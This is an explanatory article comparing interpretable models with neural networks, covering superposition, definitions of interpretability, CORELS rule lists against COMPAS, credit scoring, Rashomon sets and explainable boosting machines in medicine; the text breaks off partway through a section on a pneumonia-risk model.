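# Can more analyzable models match the capabilities of neural networks?

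## What it means to replace a neural network with an analyzable model

A neural network is a computer model whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data rather than rules written by a programmer. Networks recognise faces, translate, write software and run chatbots, and they usually outperform every other kind of model on text and images. But they are hard to understand. Engineers can print out every number in a network and still be unable to tell why it turned down one loan applicant and accepted another. Some researchers study the networks themselves, while others try to do the same job with an *analyzable model*, whose form lets people read its computation or derive its behaviour mathematically. People have long disagreed about how much performance is lost by doing this, and much of the disagreement depends on what they mean by "replace" and "analyzable".

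### What a network computes, and why its weights explain so little

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each layer is made of neurons. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, most commonly ReLU, which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. For a neuron with weights 2 and −4 and a constant of −1, inputs of 3 and 1 give 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, so the output is 1. If the second input rises to 2, the sum drops to −3 and the output is 0. A whole layer computes h = ReLU(Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W is the table of weights, b is the list of constants, and h is the list of outputs. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on examples, so nobody decides what any individual weight is for.

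The transformer, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, arranges these parts around a running total. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this total as a list of numbers at each position in a text. Attention modules move information between positions, blocks of neurons transform the list at each position, and every component adds its result to what is already there. All of these steps are arithmetic that a person with enough patience could check.

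But the arithmetic doesn't show what the numbers represent. A weight determines how strongly one neuron affects another, which would help explain the network if each neuron represented one thing, but many don't. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, illustrates this with a neuron that responds to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens, depending on context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

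The leading explanation is *superposition*, the packing of more concepts into a network than it has neurons. It works because most concepts are absent most of the time. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two concepts, each present independently with probability p, are stored in a single number. The number is the first concept minus the second. A decoder that treats a positive value as the first concept and a negative value as the second is wrong only when both are present, because they cancel and it detects neither. If each concept is present in one input in a hundred, both are present in one in ten thousand, and the decoder recovers about 99 percent of the variation in each. Storing one concept perfectly and discarding the other would produce fifty times as much squared error. This result requires a nonlinear decoder,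 since the best linear one recovers only half the variation, however rare the concepts are.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training finds such arrangements by itself. They trained small networks to pass five concepts of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the concepts were almost always present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in a pentagon. Larger spaces leave far more room for this, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In a network that stores concepts this way, each concept lies along a direction that involves many neurons, and a single weight contributes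 to many unrelated connections between concepts.

It is less certain how much of the trouble in large language models comes from superposition. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in these models as a hypothesis. Shi and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to several concepts even without it. For example, if two neurons store two concepts and the arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both concepts even though the concepts don't overlap. A design that eliminated superposition would therefore not necessarily have readable neurons.

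### Explaining, approximating and replacing

People confronted with an opaque network have tried three different things, and the literature often runs them together.

A *post-hoc explanation* leaves the network in place and describes it afterwards, using a separate method. For example, a saliency map highlights the pixels that most affected an image classifier's answer. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that this approach doesn't reduce predictive performance. Its weakness is faithfulness, the degree to which the explanation describes the computation the network actually performs. Lipton noted that moving a single pixel can yield a very different map, and warned that a method tuned to satisfy its audience may produce plausible but wrong explanations.

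A *surrogate* is a simpler model that imitates another model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) describes how to build one by feeding inputs to the opaque model, collecting its outputs, and fitting an interpretable model, such as a decision tree, to those pairs. People can then read the tree, but the network still makes the decisions. A surrogate is judged by its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the original, and surrogates do give different outputs on some inputs. Even a close match in behaviour is weak evidence about mechanism, because two models can reach the same answers in different ways. Researchers who trace computations inside language models also use the term "replacement models" for models in which sparse, more readable parts stand in for a network's neuron blocks. Despite the name, these are surrogates, because they approximate the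 network so that researchers can study it.

A *substitute* replaces the network, so what matters is how well it performs the task, not how closely it matches the network. A decision tree is a surrogate if an auditor reads it to understand a bank's network while the network still makes the decisions. The same tree becomes a substitute if the bank switches the network off and lets the tree decide, even if the tree learned by imitating the network (a procedure known as distillation). Because a substitute serves as its own explanation, the worry about whether the explanation is faithful mostly goes away. The drawback is that a substitute may perform worse than the network. Candidates include rule lists, additive models, kernel machines, programs, sparse transformers and concept-based language models.

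Post-hoc tools can still be useful to people who build substitutes. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such designs, recommends using these tools to stress-test models that are already supposed to be readable.

### Three senses of "analyzable"

Lipton complained in 2016 that researchers called their models interpretable without defining the word. He split transparency into three properties, which together give an adequate definition of "analyzable".

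Under the strictest definition, a model is analyzable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction by hand in reasonable time. Lipton calls this simulatability. It depends at least as much on the model's size as on its type. A person could work through a rule list with five lines but not one with five thousand, and Lipton concluded that a compact neural network may be more transparent than an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable model classes, therefore caps the depth of its decision trees.

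Decomposability is a weaker property, which requires each part of the model to have a meaning. A node in a medical decision tree might test whether diastolic blood pressure is over 150, and a doctor can judge that node without keeping the rest of the tree in mind. The inputs must also have meaning, which rules out anonymous or heavily processed ones. A part's meaning can depend on which other inputs the model has. In Lipton's example, a linear model may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight for flu risk, depending on whether the inputs include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. The weight is easy to read in both cases, but in one of them it would mislead a reader who took it as a fact about vaccines.

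The last property is that people can derive the model's behaviour mathematically. Lipton's version, algorithmic transparency, concerned the learning procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, which is generally not possible for a deep network. Later writers extended the property to the finished model, and this broader version is the one that matters for kernel machines. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) requires only that a user be able to inspect the model through mathematical analysis, and counts nearest-neighbour classification, which copies the label of the most similar stored example, as meeting this requirement.

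Kernel machines also show how far the properties can come apart. Such a model predicts with the formula

f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + α₂K(x, x₂) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ),

where x₁ to xₙ are the training examples, K measures the similarity between two inputs, and the α's are fitted coefficients. In a standard version, fitting them means solving one system of linear equations with one solution. A mathematician can hardly ask for more, and can go on to prove things about the model's errors. Now let the training set hold 50,000 photographs. A single prediction sums 50,000 similarities, each computed over thousands of pixels, and no individual coefficient means anything to anybody. The formula is exact, and as an explanation of why this photograph came out as a dog it is close to worthless.

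*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the properties as nested, so that any model a person can run by hand also has the other two. That is plausible for small models. But the kernel machine shows that a model can have at least one of the other properties without being one a person can run by hand, so knowing only that a model is "analyzable" tells us very little about what an overseer could do with it.

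### Measuring what is lost

A *capability gap* is the difference in performance between an analyzable model and the best opaque model on the same task. For classifiers, it is usually measured by the error rate on examples held out from training. The same gap can be described in different ways. If the analyzable model has a 4 percent error rate and the opaque model has 2 percent, the gap is two percentage points, but the analyzable model also makes twice as many errors.

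Language models are commonly compared by pretraining loss, their average error in predicting text. Differences in loss look tiny, so it helps to convert them into compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Suppose, for illustration, that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. A model whose loss is 1 percent too high then needs about 22 percent more compute to match the other model. If its exponent is also slightly worse, say −0.048, the gap grows with scale, and each thousandfold increase in compute adds another 1.4 percent to the ratio of the losses. A single pair of models isn't enough to tell whether that ratio stays constant or grows with compute, so *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares whole curves, fitted to ordinary and interpretable models trained across three orders of magnitude of compute.

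Whether an analyzable model matches a neural network can depend on what the experimenter holds equal. With equal but scarce data, the two may tie even if the network would do better given a hundred times more. Some analyzable methods cannot be trained on that much data. A standard kernel machine compares every pair of training examples, so ten times the data requires a hundred times the comparisons. Comparing models with equal numbers of parameters is often unfair. A kernel machine has one coefficient per training example, which makes its parameter count nearly meaningless. A transformer with most of its weights forced to zero looks small if one counts only the remaining weights, but Barez and colleagues report that training one takes substantially more compute than ordinary training. Holding compute equal accounts for that overhead, which makes it the hardest test for most substitutes. It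 is arguably too hard on young methods, since engineers have spent years tuning chips and software for standard networks.

Comparisons between analyzable models and neural networks rarely include the human labour involved. Lipton cited a medical case in which linear models approached a neural network's performance only after people had heavily engineered the inputs, which made the inputs much harder to interpret.

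### The claim that accuracy and interpretability conflict

The Berkeley statistician Leo Breiman gave the classic statement of the trade-off in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), where he wrote that in prediction "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict". His main example was his own work on decision trees. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. When he showed a group of Colorado judges a large tree explaining delays in criminal cases, he overheard one say that he had always known a particular district was slow.

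Breiman's alternative to the single decision tree was the random forest, which grows perhaps a hundred trees, randomly chooses the variables each split may use, and predicts the class that gets the most votes from the trees. The forest made fewer errors than a single tree on all ten data sets he compared. Error fell from 12.4 to 3.4 percent on letter recognition, from 5.9 to 2.9 percent on a breast cancer data set, and from 14.8 to 8.6 percent on satellite images. Breiman gave forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because the votes of a hundred trees are hard to follow.

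These numbers support a weaker claim than the slogan makes. Breiman compared one readable method with one opaque method, and a better readable method could have narrowed the gap. The gap also varied a great deal with the data. On the diabetes data, the readable method had an error rate of 25.3 percent and the opaque one 24.2 percent, a difference many clinics would gladly accept for a model they could read. In the same paper, Breiman stressed that a data set often admits many different models with nearly the same error, an effect he named after the film *Rashomon*. If good models are that plentiful, some of them may be simple, which is the core of the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's later argument for the opposite view.

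Breiman advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards, which is post-hoc explanation rather than substitution. He denied that anyone whose goal is information about the world has to choose between accuracy and interpretability.

### A funder's doubts, and the standard to meet

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a request for research proposals in technical AI safety, gave a more recent sceptical verdict, though it included "more transparent architectures" among its 21 listed areas. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, wanted language models designed from the ground up to be more interpretable. It suggested eliminating superposition, making models easier to analyse mathematically, or building them from modules that each make sense. Projects had to eventually produce a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a small open model with about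 70 million parameters, and applicants had to check whether the new model was in fact easier to interpret. The funder did not require parity with standard transformers, because it saw value in simpler models as stand-ins for studying opaque ones.

Open Philanthropy also marked the area with a dagger, meaning that the topic faced a high bar, and encouraged applicants with other options to choose those. It considered the topic promising in the abstract but wrote that it had historically exerted "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". It added that it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. The guide didn't list failed projects to support this judgement, and it used the same wording for conceptual research on AI risk. The judgement still deserves some weight because the grantmaker very much wanted such work to succeed.

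In the guide, the funder warns that converting part of a model into natural language, a Bayes net (a diagram of probabilistic dependencies) or a Boolean circuit (made of AND, OR and NOT gates) does not by itself count as significant progress in interpretability, since even matrix multiplication can be described in natural language. Similarly, a circuit of ten million gates has an exact form and simple parts, but nobody can run it by hand or say what a given gate is for.

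A general substitute has to match the strongest neural networks, and matching Pythia-70m is only the minimum. Barez and colleagues (2026) describe evaluations of language models that cover professional and academic knowledge across many fields, long documents, mathematical reasoning and coding. They also describe AI capabilities as having improved exponentially over recent decades, so a substitute that takes years to build would have to match stronger networks than those that existed when work on it began. A model that only has to score loan applications or flag a likely stroke has a much lower standard to meet, because it only has to match the best opaque model on one table of data.

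## Short rule lists and scores in courts, lending and diagnosis

Courts, banks and hospitals keep much of their information as *tabular data*, in rows and columns where each column has its own meaning, such as age, debt or number of past arrests. Cynthia Rudin of Duke University has argued for years that analyzable models lose little or no accuracy on such data. In her best-known paper on the subject, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she urged people who make high-stakes decisions to use readable models instead of black boxes, meaning models that are too complicated to understand or that a company keeps secret. Many of her examples are analyzable in the strictest sense, because a person can work out a prediction by hand in under a minute.

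### Why Rudin rejects the trade-off

Rudin called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. With well-prepared data and meaningful columns, she wrote, there is often no significant difference in performance between complicated classifiers, such as neural networks and random forests, and simple ones, such as rule lists and logistic regression (which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability). She also thought the evidence for the conflict was poor. DARPA, a US Defense Department research agency, had published a chart showing accuracy falling as explainability rises, but the chart contained no data and its axes had no units.

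Her own experience suggested the opposite. She had worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid from messy records going back more than a century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms she tried differed by at most 1 percent. She got much larger improvements by seeing what a model was doing and correcting the data. In Scallan's interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she recalled that her first black box recommended nonsensical repairs, but when she showed the power engineers her simple models, they could help her fix them. This is good evidence that readable models are easier to debug, but it isn't a clean comparison of accuracy, because the data improved along with the model.

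Rudin also argued that explanations of black boxes must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it. One that agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time is wrong about one person in ten. This argument is a little too strong, because an explanation can leave things out without being false, but leaving things out also causes problems. In one of Rudin's examples, two saliency maps for the same photograph look essentially the same, although one highlights the evidence that it shows a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it shows a transverse flute.

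Rudin uses a court example to show that a surrogate can match a model's outputs but not its reasons. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS might not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history.

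### How CORELS finds a provably best rule list

Ordinary methods for building rule lists and decision trees are a poor way to test Rudin's claim. Most of them are greedy, so they add whichever condition helps most at each step and never revise earlier choices. If a greedy tree does badly, we can't tell whether simple models are too weak for the task or the method missed a good one.

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, removed this ambiguity for rule lists with an algorithm called CORELS. A rule list is a series of if-then statements that ends with a default. The first statement whose condition is true for a person determines the prediction, and the later ones don't matter. CORELS looks for the list d with the lowest value of

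R(d) = ℓ(d) + λK,

where ℓ(d) is the fraction of training examples that the list gets wrong, K is the number of rules, and λ is a penalty for each rule. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth having only if it reduces the error by more than one percentage point.

There are too many possible lists to try them all. In the main experiment, CORELS had about 122 possible conditions to choose from. There are 1.8 million ways to arrange three of them in order and 25 billion ways to arrange five, and for ten the number has 21 digits. CORELS instead uses branch and bound, a standard technique for searching enormous sets. It starts with an empty list, adds one rule at a time, and for each partial list calculates a lower limit on R for every list that begins the same way. The limit is easy to calculate because once a rule has applied to a person, no later rule can change the prediction. Every longer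 list therefore makes at least the mistakes that the partial list has already made, and its penalties are at least as large.

Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best list so far has three rules and an error rate of 30 percent, so that R = 0.33. A partial list of four rules that already gets 29.5 percent of the examples wrong has a limit of 0.295 + 0.04 = 0.335. Because this is above 0.33, CORELS can discard every list that begins with those four rules without checking any of them. If the four rules got only 28.5 percent wrong, the limit would be 0.325, so CORELS would check the four-rule list itself. It would still discard every longer list that begins with those rules, because adding even one rule would raise the limit to at least 0.335.

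Several other results shrink the search. A rule that applies to less than a fraction λ of the examples can't belong to the best list, because deleting it would save λ and add fewer mistakes than that. The best list can't have more than 1/(2λ) rules, because a list with no rules, which always predicts the more common outcome, is wrong at most half the time. When two partial lists contain the same conditions in a different order, CORELS keeps only the better one, because both leave the same people for later rules. Without this last shortcut, Angelino and colleagues could not solve most problems of realistic size.

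When no partial lists remain, CORELS has evaluated or ruled out every possible list, which certifies that the best one it found is optimal. It generally found the best list within seconds and finished the proof in about ten minutes. The proof applies only to the training data, the chosen λ and the conditions that the researchers supplied. Experiments are needed to determine whether the list works on new people and whether another kind of model would do better.

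### Three rules against COMPAS

One of the lists that CORELS found predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years:

- If the defendant is 18 to 20 years old and male, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, predict no.

The list flags a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not a 40-year-old with three prior offences.

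Angelino and colleagues compared lists like this one with COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors and whose owner keeps the formula secret. The lists they tested had slightly different age bands, and some had a fourth rule. They used 6,907 records from ProPublica's data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. The CORELS lists made correct predictions for 66.5 percent of held-out defendants, and COMPAS did so for 66.0 percent, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. Each figure varied by almost two points from one test group to another, so the two methods were about equally accurate. Random forests, support vector machines and six other algorithms were not better by a statistically significant margin.

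Matching COMPAS is a modest achievement, because COMPAS is not a neural network or even a product of machine learning. Rudin notes that experts designed it and that it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. CORELS also had the advantage of training on Broward County's own records. The tie with random forests is better evidence for her view, although the comparison included no neural network.

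The data also has a serious fault. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had removed people whose records didn't cover a full two years, unless they had already reoffended. This left in 998 repeat offenders who should also have been removed, and it raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. Correcting the mistake barely changes the accuracy of COMPAS, which is about 66 percent, but predicting that nobody will reoffend becomes right about 64 percent of the time instead of 55, so COMPAS improves on that prediction by much less. All of these models may be close to the limit of what the records can predict, and when no model can predict an outcome well, simple and complicated ones tend to be about equally accurate.

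A list that needs only age, sex and prior offences also leaves far fewer chances for data-entry errors than a long questionnaire. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, and the mistakes are independent, about 73 percent of questionnaires with 130 entries will contain at least one. CORELS and COMPAS both wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones, and with CORELS the likely reason is visible. Its lists rely on youth and past offences, and Black defendants in the data were younger on average and had 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. A readable list can still be unfair, but people can identify and dispute the particular rule they object to.

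### Scores for clinics and lenders

Doctors and courts have also long used scores, usually built by hand, in which each fact about a person adds or subtracts a few points. Rudin describes RiskSLIM, an algorithm that searches for the whole-number points that best fit the data, with a penalty for every item in the score. One RiskSLIM score predicts arrest within three years of release from five items. For instance, having at least two prior arrests adds a point, and being 40 or older at release subtracts one. The predicted risk is 1/(1 + e^(1 − score)), which is 11.9 percent for a score of −1, 50 percent for a score of 1 and 95.3 percent for a score of 4. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months adding, removing and rounding items by hand before RiskSLIM helped him with a screening scale for adult attention-deficit disorder.

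In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO released about 10,000 anonymised applications for home equity credit lines, with 23 columns each, and held a public contest to predict which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. According to Rudin, the organisers told entrants to create a black box and explain it afterwards. FICO described the task more neutrally, as creating models that were both accurate and explainable. Rudin's team decided against a black box partly because every column was already meaningful, as *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) notes.

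The team's model sorts the columns into ten groups, such as delinquency and length of credit history. For each group it adds up points and converts the total into a probability of default, then combines the ten probabilities into a final one. The team constrained the model so that an improvement in certain columns can never raise the predicted risk. Every part of the model has a meaning, though few people would want to run it by hand.

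*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared it with many other models. Each of those was tested on the original columns and again after the columns were turned into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a borrower's external risk estimate is below 64.

| Model | Accuracy, original columns | Accuracy, yes-or-no columns |
|---|---|---|
| The team's model | not applicable | 73.8% |
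| XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Best neural network | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Random forest | 67.9% | 69.7% |

The readable model came out slightly ahead, but the differences among the top models are small compared with the variation of about two points between test groups. Preparing the data made a bigger difference than choosing the model. The yes-or-no questions raised a two-layer neural network from 68.4 to 73.1 percent, and plain logistic regression then did just as well. Another readable model, a rule-learning method by the IBM researchers who also entered the contest, reached only 71.1 percent.

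Chen and colleagues ran the rival models themselves, which is a reason for some caution because, as Rudin has warned, researchers tend to put more effort into tuning their own method than its competitors. The prizes are not much help in settling how the models compare. FICO honoured teams from IBM, Duke and New York University, but it judged the winning entry by how useful its explanations were to a data scientist and how long they took to go through.

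### Why many near-ties might include a simple model

Rudin's explanation for all these ties builds on the effect that Breiman named after *Rashomon*. The *Rashomon set* is all the models in a given class whose accuracy is close to the best in that class. If the best model is wrong 30 percent of the time and one percentage point counts as close, the set contains every model in the class that is wrong at most 31 percent of the time. Rudin theorized in 2018 that a large and varied Rashomon set probably contains a simple model, but did not prove it.

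Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, tried to explain where large Rashomon sets come from. Their answer is noise in the outcomes. Whether someone reoffends may depend on whether he or she finds a job, for example, and no database holds that information in advance. The argument runs as follows:

1. Noise makes a model's performance more variable. Suppose a model gets 10 percent of examples wrong, and then a fifth of the labels flip at random. It now gets 26 percent wrong. The variance of its error on a single example, p(1 − p), rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
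2. Higher variance makes training results less trustworthy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of any good model exceeds its training error by at most (2/(3n))·log(N/δ) + √((2σ²/n)·log(N/δ)), where n is the number of examples, N is the number of good models and σ² is the largest variance among them. With 5,000 examples, a million good models and δ = 0.05, raising σ² from 0.09 to 0.19 raises this limit from 2.7 to 3.8 percentage points.
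3. Analysts notice that their models do worse on held-out data than in training, so they switch to a simpler class of models, such as shallower decision trees.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is nearly as good as the best one. As trees get deeper, the number of bad trees grows exponentially faster than the number of good ones, so going back to shallow trees removes mostly bad ones.

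With so many good models left, the analyst has a decent chance of finding an even simpler one that does about as well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that label noise forces the analyst to simplify to avoid fitting the noise, even if the process behind the data is complicated.

Only parts of this argument are theorems. Semenova and colleagues proved that several kinds of label noise increase variance. They also proved the limit on the gap between training and true error, but a higher limit allows a bigger gap without showing that there is one. The switch to simpler models is a claim about how analysts behave, which they simulated by adding noise to four real data sets and choosing the depth of a decision tree by its performance on held-out data. The best depth fell as the noise increased. Their proof that simpler classes have a larger share of good models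 covers only decision trees, under certain assumptions, though they observed the same pattern on 19 data sets. None of this guarantees that a particular noisy table has a simple model that matches the best neural network. Rudin made a stronger claim in her interview with Scallan, saying that she and her collaborators had shown "under very general conditions" that simple models perform as well as complex ones on noisy data.

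The argument should weaken with more data, because the limit in the second step's formula shrinks as n grows, which should reduce the pressure to simplify. Noise explains ties on 7,000 defendants or 10,000 borrowers better than it would explain ties on a hundred million cases.

*Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to find the entire Rashomon set, which is all the rule lists that perform nearly as well as the best one, instead of a single best list. An analyst could then look through the set for a list that is fairer or that experts find more sensible.

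### Broader comparisons

Individual successes could come from picking convenient data sets, so large benchmarks are a useful check. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real tables. On the 79 classification tables, explainable boosting machines (a modern type of additive model) did slightly better than the rest, and naive Bayes, a basic probabilistic method, did worse. The other methods' results overlapped too much to rank them. Rudin would expect something like this similarity in average performance, but the gap between the best and worst method on a given table was often not negligible.

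On the 137 regression tables, where the task is to predict a quantity, the models had a clear ranking by contrast. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula) were at the top, and plain linear models and single decision trees were in the bottom group. Choosing the most familiar readable models would therefore have reduced accuracy. The benchmark didn't include any black boxes, so it can't measure the capability gap between them and readable models. The paper cites a narrower comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, mainly of additive models, as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off.

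In the same benchmark, provably optimal sparse decision trees, which come from the same line of work as CORELS, were much smaller than ordinary greedy trees and only slightly less accurate. They took roughly a hundred times as long to train.

FlowXAI, a lymphoma classifier from July 2026, uses data from flow cytometry, which tags the cells in a blood sample with fluorescent antibodies and measures the light from each cell. FlowXAI first screens out structurally unusual samples from its training data. It then classifies each patient through a series of levels that follow doctors' usual diagnostic priorities, and reports how trustworthy each diagnosis is. In repeated tests on 19,493 blood samples, it performed about as well as a deep-learning system while using roughly a hundredth as many training samples.

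FlowXAI also outperformed the neural network when only FlowXAI's high-confidence diagnoses were counted. That is less impressive, because a network would probably improve too if its hardest cases were set aside. The whole evaluation was retrospective, and FlowXAI still has to be tested on new patients in a working clinic. Even so, this is one of the more convincing results for Rudin's position, because the comparison was with a deep network on a difficult task that normally requires an expert.

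### Pixels and prototypes

One objection is that all of these data sets had meaningful columns before anyone trained a model. Even in flow cytometry, people chose the antibodies because they reveal something about a cell. In a photograph, the brightness of a single pixel means almost nothing, so a rule such as "if pixel 4,017 is dark, predict a sparrow" would be useless. Words carry more meaning than pixels, but their meaning depends on the words around them. The argument from noise is also weak for photographs, because people mostly agree on whether one shows a dog.

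Rudin accepts much of this. She wrote in 2018 that the choice of algorithm affects performance on images and speech, and that it makes no sense to look for a model that uses only a few pixels. When she told Scallan in 2026 that black boxes have no general advantage, her examples were loan decisions, criminal risk and health care, where the data are too noisy to support much complexity.

To make image classification more interpretable, Rudin and her colleagues added a *prototype layer* to the end of a neural network. During training, this layer picks out parts of training photographs that are typical of each class, such as the head or feathers of a blue jay. The network then measures how closely parts of a new photograph resemble each prototype and chooses the class with the largest weighted sum of similarities. In one example, it identified a clay-coloured sparrow from the head, throat, feathers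 and abdomen. Rudin reported that these networks were harder to train than ordinary ones but approximately as accurate as the networks they started from. By 2021, she was saying in slides for the Philadelphia Fed that interpretable models in computer vision can be as accurate as black boxes.

The similarities are a faithful explanation as far as they go, because they are the numbers that the network adds up. But a prototype network is much less analyzable than a rule list, because an ordinary deep network still processes the photograph before the prototype layer and determines which image parts count as similar. A birdwatcher can see that the network matched a sparrow's throat to a stored example of a throat, but not whether it did so because of the colour, the texture or the branch in the background.

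## Additive models on medical and other tabular data

Explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which did so well in the benchmark of readable methods, are a kind of *additive model*, which predicts by adding up contributions from single inputs and sometimes from pairs of inputs. A rule list might test whether a defendant is under 21, whereas an additive model has a curve that gives every age its own effect on the risk. Additive models are analyzable in that people can read their computation, because each part has a meaning and its share of any prediction can be read off a graph. In medicine, this has let researchers find and correct a dangerous pattern that would have stayed hidden in a neural network. But in large benchmarks, additive models are less accurate on average than the best opaque models, and the gap widened considerably in 2026.

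### How an EBM learns its curves

A generalized additive model with pairwise terms has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of inputs, which people can view as a heat map. The function g converts the outcome to a scale on which adding makes sense. For a probability p, this is usually the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value while p stays between 0 and 1. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs.

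For example, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) presents such a model for predicting a pneumonia patient's risk of death. A baseline of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10 percent risk. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If the patient's other features add nothing, the total is −0.85, or a 30 percent risk.

Statisticians invented additive models in the 1980s and usually built the curves from splines, which are smooth and tend to miss sudden jumps. An EBM builds them from shallow decision trees instead:

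1. It starts with the same prediction for everyone and calculates the errors that remain.
2. It takes one input, such as age, and fits a small tree to those errors using age alone. The tree might give +0.2 to people over 70 and −0.1 to everyone else. The EBM adds a small fraction of this to the age curve.
3. It recalculates the errors, does the same for the next input, and keeps going around all the inputs, usually for thousands of rounds.
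4. It then keeps these curves and checks how much each possible pair of inputs would reduce the remaining errors. It adds the most useful pairs and fits their surfaces with small trees that use only those two inputs.

Because every tree in the age curve uses only age, thousands of trees still add up to one step-shaped curve. A random forest also adds up many trees, but its trees mix inputs, so their sum can't be split into one graph per input. Caruana and colleagues chose the number of pairs by cross-validation, which tests each choice on data held out from training. They also repeated the training on 100 random resamples of the patients, which let them average the results and put error bars on every curve.

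### What a sum of curves can't express

Suppose that a transplant fails whenever exactly one of the donor and the recipient carries a certain marker, and that all four combinations are equally common. The failure rate is 50 percent whether or not the donor has the marker, so the donor's curve is flat. The recipient's curve is flat for the same reason, and the model predicts a 50 percent risk for everyone.

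No other pair of curves would solve the problem. In any sum of two curves, the score for "both" plus the score for "neither" must equal the score for "donor only" plus the score for "recipient only", because both totals add up the same four numbers. A correct model needs the first total to be low and the second to be high. A pair term fixes this by giving each combination its own score. With −3 for the two matching combinations and +3 for the two mismatched ones, the predicted risks are about 5 and 95 percent.

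Pair terms also fail if the outcome depends on whether an odd number of *three* conditions hold. Knowing any two of the conditions doesn't help predict the outcome, which still depends entirely on the third, so every heat map is flat and the model again predicts 50 percent. The model would need a three-way term, which a single heat map can't show.

Adding more terms also makes the model harder to read. With 30 inputs there are 30 curves, which a doctor could look through in an afternoon. But there are 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible triples. A model that used every pair would spread the effect of each input over one curve and 29 heat maps. EBMs stay readable only by leaving out nearly all of the possible pairs and triples. The pneumonia model had 46 inputs and used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

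Even single-input terms can be too numerous for a person to read. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, with 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For each of three patients, they showed the six terms that added most to the risk, rather than the whole model. One patient had received high doses of several cancer drugs, and six drug terms alone more than tripled the odds of readmission. A doctor can check an explanation like that, but probably nobody has read all 4,456 terms to look for mistakes.

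### The asthma mistake

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could decide which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed. The idea was to predict each patient's probability of dying, admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

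A less accurate method in the same project learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a system that used the pattern to decide whom to admit might have sent them home without that care.

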